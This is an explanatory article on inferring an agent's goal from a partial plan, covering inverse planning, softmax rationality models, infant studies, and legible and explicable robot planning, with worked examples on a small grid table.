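# Inferring an agent's goal from a partial plan: inverse planning and the observer model behind legible and predictable robots

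## What does an observer have to work out from half a plan?

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Psychologists study how people do this. Roboticists write programs that infer goals, and programs that choose robot movements people can easily interpret. One influential account of goal inference is inverse planning, in which the observer asks which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to act as the agent did. Much of the difficulty is that the observer usually needs the answer before the action is finished.

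*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses the running example of a robot and a person clearing a table together. A red object and a green object stand near each other, and the robot reaches for one of them. The person plans to pick up the other, so they have to work out which one the robot is reaching for before its hand arrives. If the hand moves straight towards the green object, the early part of its path may fit the red one just as well. If it first bends away from the red object, the person knows almost at once that it is reaching for the green one, although nobody would have expected the detour.

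Here the robot is the agent and the person is the observer. A goal is a state of the world the agent is trying to bring about, such as holding the green object. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent actually goes through. A prefix is the part of the trajectory the observer has seen so far. A completion is any continuation of the prefix that reaches a given goal, and one prefix usually has many completions, leading to several different goals. The observer's model of the agent is the set of assumptions, any of which may be wrong, that the observer makes about the agent's goal, costs, available actions and starting state.

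### Two ways to write down a planning problem

Classical planning assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses PDDL, the standard language for classical planning. The initial state is a list of facts, such as that the gripper is empty and the cup is on the table. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds.

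A Markov decision process allows actions to have uncertain outcomes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate this with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, a table gives the probability of each place the ball may land, and every stroke carries a penalty of one. Because the player cannot know where the ball will land, a solution has to give the best action from every position rather than a fixed list of shots.

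The example from here on is a small table divided into squares. The hand moves one square at a time, forward (F), left (L) or right (R), and each move has a cost of 1. The red object is two squares forward and one to the left of the hand. The green object is two squares forward and two to the right. The shortest plans for reaching the red object take 3 moves, and there are three of them: FFL, FLF and LFF. The shortest plans for reaching the green object take 4 moves, and there are six, from FFRR to RRFF.

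### The principle of rational action

The observed part of a plan does not determine the goal by itself. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend in the kitchen pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The same pouring could be meant to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. They call this an inverse problem and compare it with vision, where infinitely many arrangements of solid objects could produce the same flat image on the retina. People still see depth because the visual system relies on assumptions, such as that light comes from above. If an assumption is wrong, the conclusion based on it may be wrong too.

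For actions, the corresponding assumption is the principle of rational action, under which actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available (Gergely and Csibra, 2003, *Teleological reasoning in infancy*).

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued for a version of this idea since *Intentional Systems* (1971) and set it out step by step in *True Believers* (1981). One can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, by assuming that it works as its makers intended. Dennett calls this the design stance. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the prediction has to come from physics instead. In a third approach, the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.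 Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case demands. Inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues describe it, uses the same principle to infer goals from behaviour rather than predict behaviour from goals.

The best-known evidence on whether people reason this way comes from infants. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds a small ball repeatedly jumping over a block to reach a larger ball, until the infants lost interest. They then removed the block. The infants looked longer when the small ball made the same jump than when it took a new, straight path, although infants generally look longer at new things. The usual interpretation is that the jump surprised them because it had become pointless. A control group had first seen the same jumps with the block out of the way, so jumping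 was pointless from the start, and these infants looked about equally long at both paths.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argued that infants can explain an action by its goal without any notion of minds. An infant just has to relate the action, an end state and the obstacles in between, and accept the end state as an explanation only if the action is the most justifiable way of getting there. Someone who knows two of these three elements can then infer the third. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, describes a later experiment in which a screen hid whatever a ball was jumping over. One-year-olds looked longer when the screen was removed and there was no obstacle, apparently because they had inferred one from the jump. An observer who assumes that an agent acts efficiently can therefore learn about its circumstances as well as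 its goal.

Infants seem to expect efficient movement, and not only because they have learned that things go straight when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this with two curved paths, for which a rule about straight lines would not predict a difference. Twenty six-month-olds watched a ball jump over several tall barriers, matching the height of each jump to the barrier. The barrier was then made very low, and the ball made either a low jump or a needlessly high one. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4.

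The effect is real but modest when pooled over many studies. Wik combined 15 papers with 1,020 infants and found a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies of what infants expect of objects and agents, and found a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, or about two seconds of extra looking. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than these figures, because Wik saw signs of publication bias, and Kunin and colleagues found it with one test but not with another.

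The studies also disagree about what an observer expects from an agent that has already behaved wastefully. In Wik's pooled control conditions, infants showed no preference either way, which Wik takes to mean that they stop expecting efficiency from such an agent. In Liu and Spelke's third experiment, infants still expected efficiency. Anyone who builds an observer model has to choose whether to treat a pointless detour as evidence about the goal or as a reason to doubt that the agent is rational at all.

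Whether a route seems efficient can also depend on more than effort. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) had 14-month-olds watch two animated figures choose between routes with blocks in the way. When each figure had to clear its own block, the infants looked longer if the figures chose the harder route, as the efficiency principle predicts. When the harder route let the figures push one large block together, the infants instead looked longer if they took the easy route separately. The effort was the same in both experiments, so an observer who counted only effort would have predicted the second result incorrectly.

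For robots, the efficiency principle has an advantage over two other ways of attributing goals that Csibra and Gergely discuss. An observer can recall what an action led to last time, but this doesn't help with a new action. The observer can also imagine being in the agent's place, but this works only as far as the two have similar bodies and preferences, which a person and a robot arm do not. Reasoning from efficiency requires neither past experience of the action nor similarity to the agent, though it does require accurate knowledge of what the agent can do.

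### Bayes' rule for goals

Efficiency separates the goals that fit a prefix well from those that fit it badly, and Bayes' rule turns that into degrees of belief. For each goal that the observer has in mind,

P(goal | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, the probability that the observer gave the goal before the agent moved. The factor before it is the likelihood of the prefix, the probability that an agent with this goal would begin in the observed way, which is calculated from a model of planning. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the observer computes the product for every goal and then divides each by their total to make the probabilities add up to one. Baker and colleagues also condition every term on the environment, because a wall in the way changes what the same step implies about the goal.

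Suppose a strict observer in the small-table example expects only optimal plans, considers all optimal plans for a given goal equally likely, and initially considers the two objects equally likely to be the goal.

| Moves seen | Cheapest red plans that begin so | Cheapest green plans that begin so | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 0.50 |
| F | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.43 |
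| FF | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 0.33 |
| R | 0 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 |

Two forward moves (FF) can begin a shortest path to either object, but they are twice as likely if the robot is heading for red. A robot heading for green has more good ways to begin, so it is less likely to choose FF. The prior can outweigh this difference. If the robot fetches the green object four times out of five, multiplying each object's prior by the likelihood of FF gives 0.2 × 1/3 for red and 0.8 × 1/6 for green, which makes green twice as likely as red.

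The strict observer fails too easily for real use. If a hand moves left and then right, its path doesn't begin an optimal plan for either object, so both products are zero and the rule gives no answer. Baker and colleagues avoid this by giving less efficient actions a lower probability instead of ruling them out, and they compared the resulting predictions with people's judgements about figures moving through mazes.

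### Legible, predictable and explicable

Csibra and Gergely distinguish two directions of inference. In action-to-goal inference, an observer works out the goal from what the agent is doing, as when they see someone putting beans in a grinder and infer that the person is making coffee. In goal-to-action inference, the observer uses the goal to predict what the agent will do next, as when they know someone wants coffee and expect them to heat water. People switch between the two all the time. For example, an observer who expects a friend to reach for the instant coffee, but sees the friend reach for the tea bags, revises their guess about the goal.

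Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined a property of robot motion for each direction of inference. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the true goal from its early part, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can foresee the motion. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion is also legible, but Dragan and Srinivasa point out that handwriting suggests otherwise. People write their diaries in their usual, predictable handwriting, and take care to make it legible only when someone else has to read it.

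A third term, "explicable", describes behaviour that fits at least one model the observer already holds. It has less to do with choosing between goals than the other two terms do.

FFRR and RRFF show that a plan can be explicable and predictable without revealing its goal early. Both are optimal plans for the green object, so both are explicable to the strict observer. They are also equally predictable after two moves, because an observer who knows the goal can see only one optimal way to finish. But the first two moves of FFRR suggest the wrong object, while the first move of RRFF reveals the goal.

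The literature does not use these words consistently. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion predictable when it matches what the observer expects. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call that explicability, and use "predictable" when there is little doubt about which plan the agent is following. In their usage, an explicable plan can be unpredictable. The small table has an example: before the hand moves, all six optimal plans for the green object are equally reasonable, so even an observer who knows the goal cannot tell which one the agent will follow.

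### Whose model counts

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and others. An observer who thinks that the robot's goal is the green object uses first-order theory of mind. The robot uses second-order theory of mind when it estimates what goal the observer attributes to it. Persiani and Hellström argue that legible planning requires second-order theory of mind, because the robot is trying to influence what the observer believes, and the observer forms that belief using their own model of the robot. Several earlier planners skipped this step by assuming that the robot and the observer share one model.

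The assumption can fail badly when the robot knows something the observer doesn't. Suppose a cable blocks the square immediately to the right of the hand, and only the robot knows. Every optimal plan for the green object now has to start with a forward move (F), so in the robot's model that move raises the probability of green from 0.50 to 0.60. The observer still uses the table above and lowers it to 0.43. A robot that used only its own model would conclude that moving forward made its goal clearer, when the move actually made the observer think the red object was more likely.

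## How does an observer turn observed steps into beliefs about goals?

When the hand on the small table moves left and then right, the strict observer cannot infer a goal, but a person watching might think that the hand was heading for the red object and slipped, or that the robot switched goals. The softer rule of Baker and colleagues lets the observer evaluate such a path one move at a time.

### Scoring one move at a time

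Suppose the agent is in state s and has goal g. For each available action a, let C(s, a, g) stand for the total cost of taking that action and then continuing to the goal. The observer assumes that the agent chooses the action with probability

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β × C(s, a, g))

Under this rule, called softmax, each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by e^β, where β is the rationality parameter. With β = 1, an action that wastes two units of cost is about 7.4 times less likely than one that wastes none.

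After each action, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, with the probability of the action given that goal as the likelihood. The updated probabilities become the priors for the next action, so the observer has an estimate of the goal at every point along the path.

From the starting square on the small table, a hand heading for red needs 3 moves in all if it first goes forward or left, and 5 if it first goes right. A hand heading for green needs 4 if it first goes forward or right, and 6 if it first goes left. Suppose β is 1, the two objects are equally likely to be the goal at the start, and the hand moves left and then right.

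| Move seen | Its probability if the goal is red | Its probability if the goal is green | Probability of green afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.50 |
| L | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.12 |
| then R | 0.107 | 0.468 | 0.37 |

The hand is back where it started, but the observer still thinks red is the more likely goal, because a noisy agent is more likely to make a mistake where more of the moves are wasteful. If the goal was red, the mistake was the move to the right, made on a square where two of the three moves were wasteful. If the goal was green, the mistake was the move to the left, the only wasteful move on the starting square.

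After two forward moves, this observer's probability is still exactly 0.50, because forward is one of two equally good moves at both steps whichever object the hand is heading for. The strict observer's probability fell to 0.33 after the same moves. The softmax rule divides probability among the moves available at each step, whereas the strict observer divided it among whole plans, which requires summing over all the ways the plan could continue.

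### What β means

Changing β changes how much the observer learns from the same two moves.

| β | Probability of green after L | Probability of green after L, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

When β is zero, the observer thinks the agent moves at random, so its movements carry no information about its goal. As β grows, a single wasteful move counts more heavily against a goal. When β is very large, the observer is close to the strict observer and finds the path extremely improbable under both goals, but can still tell which goal makes it less improbable.

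β describes the observer's expectations, and the agent may in fact be more or less careful than that. It also has to absorb whatever the observer's model leaves out. If a robot avoids one side of the table because its cable is short, an observer who doesn't know about the cable will see the avoidance as noise. The number also depends on the units of cost: if every move cost 2 instead of 1, half the β would give the same predictions.

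The small-table example takes C to be the lowest possible cost of finishing. The maze models use a slightly different quantity, defined in an appendix to Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012). In this definition, the cost of an action includes the cost of mistakes the agent can expect to make later if it keeps choosing by the same softmax rule all the way to the goal. The definition is circular, because the choice probabilities and the costs depend on each other. Baker solves it by value iteration, which starts with a guess at the cost from every square, works out the choice probabilities, uses them to recalculate the costs, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Two routes of equal length can then have different expected costs if mistakes are harder to undo on one of them.

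The computer has to solve this problem once for every possible goal. That is quick in a small maze with a few goals, but larger problems need approximations. Inferring the goal of an agent that plans only a few steps ahead requires a different model of planning.

### Changes of mind and errands

Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her original destination. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next destination. Each explanation assumes something different about what a goal can be, and Baker and colleagues model each one separately.

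The fixed-goal model (M1) allows one goal per path. It can only treat a detour as noise, so it needs a low β to fit paths with detours.

In the changing-goal model (M2), the agent draws a new goal with probability γ after each move, and may draw the same one again. The observer therefore shifts each belief a fraction γ of the way back to its starting value before weighing the next move, so a larger γ makes old evidence lose influence faster. With γ = 0.25, the probability of green falls to 0.12 after the hand moves left. Allowing for a possible change of goal raises it to 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.21. When the hand then moves right, it rises to 0.55, whereas the fixed-goal observer, who saw the same two moves, ended at 0.37.

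The subgoal model (M3) lets the agent pass through another place on its way to the final goal, and κ is the prior probability that it has such a subgoal. An M3 observer could suppose that the hand had something to do on the square to the left. Since any square might be a subgoal, the observer divides κ among all of them, so each one starts out improbable.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues included a heuristic (H) that uses only the latest move. It is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, so the agent picks a new goal after every move and earlier moves are irrelevant. On the small table, the probability of green under H is 0.81 after the move to the right.

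### Three experiments in mazes

In the first experiment, 16 participants from MIT watched animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three goals marked A, B and C. A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, while C had four possible positions. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien reached a goal. Participants then chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it.

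The second experiment used 16 participants and 95 animations from the same mazes. Participants watched a longer path, then saw a mark at an earlier point on it and rated which goal the alien had in mind at that point. In the third, 23 participants predicted a path from a new starting point.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings. Baker and colleagues repeatedly fitted each model's parameters to a random part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, so that a model would not score well merely because it was flexible.

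| Task | Fixed goal (M1) | Changing goal (M2) | Subgoals (M3) | Latest move (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal, mid-path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal, looking back | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

When the wall was solid, every alien had to go round the top of it. This early part of the path was about equally good for reaching A or B, so participants rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, an alien heading for B could have gone straight through. If it went round the top anyway, participants thought B less likely, although the alien had made the same moves as before. They treated the unused shortcut as evidence about its goal. If the alien then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B, which the changing-goal model explains as a probable change of mind by the alien.

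In the same mazes, only the changing-goal model matched participants' ratings at both the tenth and eleventh steps. At the tenth step, just after the alien had passed the wall, its latest move fitted A and B equally well. Participants who had seen it go round the wall instead of through the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic rated them nearly equal, because the relevant evidence was several moves old. At the eleventh step the alien sometimes turned clearly towards B, and participants abandoned A at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because it gave the whole earlier path as much weight as the turn, and the subgoal model moved only weakly towards B.

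The models differ more when observers look back at an earlier point. An observer who knows the whole path can use moves from before and after the marked point. M1 and M3 assume that the alien had one final goal throughout, so they predict the same answer wherever the mark is, but participants gave different answers for different points on the same path. The subgoal model's exact score seems to depend on the analysis, since *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) reported correlations of around 0.78 for a version of it on this task. The changing-goal model was well ahead in both analyses.

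The best settings of the changing-goal model also differed between the two tasks. β was 2 and γ was 0.25 for judgements made mid-path, compared with 0.5 and 0.65 for judgements looking back. The second pair of values describes an observer who expects much noisier aliens and many more changes of mind. The settings may have differed because the instructions for the second experiment said scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go, or because looking back was harder. Someone who wants to use the model in a robot therefore can't assume that β and γ from one task hold in another.

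### Predicting what comes next

An observer who is unsure of the goal can still predict the agent's next actions, by working out what the agent would do under each goal and weighting each prediction by the probability of that goal:

P(future actions | past actions) = Σ P(future actions | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

The sum runs over all the goals the observer has in mind. After the hand on the small table has moved left and right, the fixed-goal observer with β = 1 gives red a probability of 0.63 and green 0.37. From the starting square, a hand heading for red would next move left with probability 0.468, and one heading for green with probability 0.063. The predicted probability of a move left is therefore 0.63 × 0.468 + 0.37 × 0.063 = 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.21 for right and 0.47 for forward. Forward is the most likely move because it suits both goals, so an observer can be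 fairly sure of the next step while unsure of the goal.

In the third maze experiment, participants watched the alien go all the way to the only marked goal. After each of four example paths, they rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point, the direct one or one that passed through a particular unmarked square. If the example paths were direct, bending only where a wall required it, participants expected the direct route. If the alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same square, they expected it to do so again, and became more confident as they saw more examples. Large detours convinced them more than small ones.

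The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, so its predictions did not correlate with the ratings. The changing-goal model could explain a detour as a change of mind, but it also failed, because an alien that changes its mind at random has no reason to visit the same square next time.

The subgoal model's success depends on giving each possible subgoal a low prior probability, because an observer who assumes enough subgoals can explain any path perfectly. With the best-fitting κ of 0.6 and a maze of 136 squares, each particular subgoal starts out about 90 times less likely than no subgoal. One small detour isn't enough evidence to overcome that difference, but several detours through the same square are.

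Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had found the same gradual change of opinion in an earlier study with 16 observers. A mouse ran repeatedly through a box to a piece of cheese. The first run was identical for all observers, but later runs all went straight to the cheese in one condition and all went by way of the same spot in the other. After the first run, observers in both conditions expected the direct route next. Those who saw the detours became more confident of another detour with every run.

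No single model of goals best predicted people's judgments in all three experiments, so a complete account has to explain how people know which kind of goal to expect. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer this too, from all the movements they have seen. To check whether this was possible, they calculated how probable each model made the aliens' paths, without using participants' ratings. The changing-goal model made the paths in the first two experiments most probable, and the subgoal model did so in the third. These models also best predicted participants' ratings in those experiments. This makes the suggestion plausible, but it doesn't test whether participants chose between kinds of goal.

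### Does the latest move do nearly as well?

The heuristic's correlations of 0.96 and 0.91 are close to the changing-goal model's 0.97 and 0.95. The differences are statistically significant, but an engineer might reasonably ask whether the better fit justifies the extra work. In the first experiment, the heuristic made large errors only in mazes with a gap, at the tenth or eleventh step. On most paths, the latest move points to the same goal as the whole history, so the two models agree.

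Those trials are few but important. In them, an agent reveals something about its goal and then makes a few uninformative moves, and an observer without memory loses what the agent revealed. A robot that swings wide early to show which object it is reaching for would gain little if its observer forgot the swing one step later.

Treating H as a rival to inverse planning is also a problem because H still relies on a model of planning. As Baker's appendix defines it, H ignores the agent's earlier moves but evaluates the latest one with the softmax rule, using expected costs that take the walls into account. Its good scores therefore show that people often need little memory of earlier moves in these mazes, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people could manage without a model of planning.

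*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer test, which includes a rule that ignores planning altogether. Its 100 participants watched a player move through a puzzle to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each door needed a key of its own colour. The full model scored moves by the estimated cost of the best plan that followed, much as in the small-table example. Its goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with people's judgements, compared with 0.17 for a heuristic based on the player always moving physically closer to the gem. The heuristic did badly partly because the puzzle requires players to walk away from a gem to fetch a key, but fetching one thing in order to get another is also an ordinary part of what people and household robots do.

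Baker's thesis reports a similar result for chasing and fleeing. Participants watched a red and a green dot move in several mazes and judged whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. In some mazes they found a dot's goal unclear even though it was moving directly towards the other dot, because the walls made the same move sensible for a dot trying to escape. A planning model predicted this uncertainty, whereas a model in which pursuers always head straight for their target gave the same answer in every maze.

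Even a very high correlation does not show how people reach their judgements. Baker points out that in simple navigation, people would give similar answers whether they reasoned from efficiency, imagined themselves in the agent's place or remembered how people usually move. This is because they have a lot of experience with navigation and behave fairly efficiently themselves. Distinguishing these methods would require situations in which people act differently from how they expect others to act.

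### When the agent may be wrong about the world

The maze experiments gave a lot of help to participants, who knew that the dots were agents and, in the first two experiments, chose from a short list of goals. The models also assumed that each agent knew the whole maze. Outside the laboratory, an observer often has to infer both what the agent believes and what it wants.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied this with a story about food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit a campus that has only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves the office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck until the Lebanese truck comes into view behind the building, then goes back to the Korean one. Participants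 concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. A model that considers only visible objects as possible goals could not have reached this conclusion, because the Mexican truck was not on campus that day.

To infer beliefs as well as desires, the observer has to replace the Markov decision process with a partially observable one, in which the agent has probabilities for different states of the world instead of certain knowledge. For each combination of initial beliefs and desires, the observer works out what the agent could see from each position, how this would change its beliefs, and which action would then serve its desires with the least effort. The observer then applies the softmax rule and Bayes' rule as before. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in a conference paper also called *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, compared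 an early version of this model with two simpler ones. In one, the student knew from the start where every truck was, and in the other, the student never learned anything on the way. The full version matched participants' judgements substantially better than either.

In these models, the observer infers how strongly an agent wants a goal from how much effort the agent accepts to reach it. Infants seem to reason this way by ten months of age. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but had to work harder for one of them. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. The result was the same whether the effort came from the height of an obstacle, its width or the steepness of a slope.

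In the gem puzzle, the player knew which boxes contained keys, but the participants didn't. If a player who needed a blue key walked past a box, participants concluded that the player believed there was no blue key in it. The model of Ying and colleagues had a correlation of 0.92 with participants' ratings of such beliefs when it started every statement at 0.5, and 0.86 when it treated all arrangements of keys as equally likely. Starting every statement at 0.5 departs from strict Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who considers all arrangements equally likely should rate "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" higher than "there is a red key in box 1" before seeing any moves, because it is true in more arrangements. Participants didn't seem to do this. The puzzle was also simpler than life in that the player was never mistaken.

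### Reaching with a real arm

A dot in a maze has a few possible moves at each step, whereas an arm can move in endless ways and has weight, joints and a limited reach. For *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (2021), Qian, Kryven and colleagues recorded two people picking up objects from a table that held 18. The people stood behind the table, started from a chair at one side, or had to get past a transparent barrier. Participants watched the beginning of each movement and guessed which object the person would pick up. In the first experiment, they saw either a video with the face blurred or an animated figure.

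The researchers compared these guesses with a planning model that simulated low-effort movements of a body with the same proportions. They also tried three rules without planning. One favoured the object nearest the wrist, and the other two extended the wrist's path as a straight line or a curve. In the first experiment, with 80 participants, the planning model predicted guesses slightly better early in the movement when the person was standing. By the end of the movement, extending the wrist's path worked about as well or better.

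The planning model's advantage was clearest in the third experiment, where 30 participants chose among fewer objects. When there was a barrier and participants had seen only 35% or 45% of the movement, the planning model gave better predictions than the curve for most participants. In one example, it identified the object as soon as the arm began to rise, as participants did, while the curve identified it only after the wrist had passed its highest point. The differences were often small, and the recordings were noisy enough that in the first experiment people watching the animated figure sometimes couldn't identify the object even at the end. But the planning model did best early in the movement and around obstacles, when a person sharing a table with a robot most needs to know what it is reaching for.

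## Why did some earlier work assume the whole plan had been seen?

Most participants in the maze and reaching studies judged an action while it was still going on. Research on explicable planning started instead with an observer who already knows the robot's goal, sees its whole plan and then decides whether the plan was reasonable. Under this complete-plan assumption, nobody has to work out how the plan might have continued.

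*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might be the easiest plan if the robot has trouble moving around, but people unaware of this trouble would find the plan baffling, even though they know the goal.

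### Distance from an expected plan

To avoid such plans, Zhang and colleagues looked for the plan that minimises

cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan)

The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot accepts in order to behave as people expect. An observer may have several plans in mind, so Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, measure the distance to the nearest one:

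inexplicability(π) = min δ(π, π′), over all expected plans π′

Here π is the robot's plan and δ is a measure of the distance between two plans. The expected plans are usually those that are optimal in the observer's model of the robot. In the binary version of this score, a plan is explicable if it is one of the expected plans and inexplicable otherwise.

Kulkarni and colleagues use a robot waiter to illustrate the problem. Customers expect it to drive between two tables, but it can only go around them, so none of its possible routes has a distance of zero from the expected one. The restaurant could put up barriers that make customers expect the longer route. The robot would then drive as before, but its route would be explicable.

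Suppose the observer knows that the hand on the small table is heading for the green object. The six optimal plans take 4 moves each. The plan LRFFRR takes 6, so it is inexplicable in the binary version and has a distance of 2 if δ is the difference in the number of moves.

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) combined three measures other than cost to compare plans. Action distance is the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Causal-link distance does the same for pairs of actions in which one makes the other possible. State-sequence distance compares the situations that the plans pass through, step by step. One measure alone can miss an obvious difference. For example, a car that changes lanes and then turns on its indicator takes the same actions as a car that signals first, so their action distance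 is zero, but their state sequences differ because the first car changes lanes with its indicator off.

To find out how these distances relate to human judgement, the researchers asked 20 licensed drivers to mark each action of a simulated car as explicable or not. A plan's score was the fraction of its actions marked explicable. A statistical model based on the three distances accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, and for 75% in a similar study of a delivery robot. The delivery model was trained on only 40 examples, which is very few for such a flexible model. In a further test with 13 driving problems, 10 people gave higher average scores to the plans chosen for explicability than to the most efficient plans on every problem.

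Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit with a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, which the robot knew but people could not see. The 13 participants could make sense of 97.3% of the robot's actions when it planned for explicability and 77.8% when it only minimised cost. Chakraborti and colleagues later objected, in their survey of interpretable behaviour, that people can say what an action is for without having expected it. Participants may also have reported what they would like the robot to do instead of what they expected. The experiments show that these methods produce plans that seem more sensible, but are weaker evidence about what people expect.

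### Why a complete plan is easier to score

For an observer who expects cheap plans more than costly ones, the likelihood of a complete plan depends only on its total cost:

P(plan | model) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the plan)

This is the softmax rule again, applied to whole plans instead of single moves. Once the plan is finished, the observer just adds up the costs of its actions. If the goal is known, the observer can also ignore the constant of proportionality, because it is the same for every plan.

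This likelihood ranks plans in the same order as their distance from the optimal cost. Since all plans for the goal have the same optimal cost to beat, the formula is equivalent to

P(plan | model) ∝ exp(−β × (cost of the plan − optimal cost))

In the limit of a very large β, only optimal plans are possible, which gives the binary version.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) used this connection to derive the older scores from a more general one. In this framework, the observer updates their beliefs after every step. The robot then receives a penalty that depends on how strongly the observer believes that the robot follows none of the models they had considered. Each step's penalty has its own weight. The framework reproduces the older scores when every weight except the last is zero and the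 observer has only one explicit model of the robot. The exponential likelihood then gives the distance in cost, and a likelihood that allows only optimal plans gives the binary version.

With those weights, the robot is not penalised for confusing people along the way, as long as the finished plan makes sense. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges in a footnote that earlier works "all considered complete plans". The footnote adds that the likelihood of a prefix requires marginalising over its completions, which means adding up the probabilities of all complete plans that begin with it.

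A planner usually produces a whole plan before the robot moves, so its designers have a whole plan to score. Some observers also see one, such as a manager who reviews a proposed plan before approving it. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call this the offline setting, and contrast it with the online setting, in which a person watches the plan unfold. Scores for complete plans suit the offline setting but cause problems when the observer has seen only part of the plan.

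### What goes wrong halfway through

Suppose the hand has moved forward twice (FF) and the observer doesn't know its goal. FF reaches neither object, so it is not a complete plan for either. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, make this explicit by assigning an infinite cost to any action sequence that does not reach the goal. The likelihood of FF is then zero for both objects, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. The same happens with every other unfinished sequence.

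Using only the cost so far avoids the zeros but doesn't help the observer tell the goals apart. FF has cost 2 moves whether the hand is heading for red or green, so exp(−2β) is the same for both. RR also has the same likelihood under both goals, although moving right twice is a very poor way to start towards the red object. The goals differ in how much the agent still has to do, and the cost so far doesn't include that.

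Other distances can make one goal seem closer only because its plans are shorter. State-sequence distance counts every step missing from the shorter sequence as a complete mismatch. FF matches two of the three steps in the red plan FFL, so their distance is 1/3, and two of the four steps in the green plan FFRR, so their distance is 1/2. Red seems closer, even though the hand has so far done exactly what the expected plan for either goal required.

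A score for the actions so far can also rise or fall as the plan continues. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense, so the score at that point is 1. The third makes no sense, which lowers the score for the finished plan to 2/3. A score can rise when an action that seemed strange turns out to have had a purpose.

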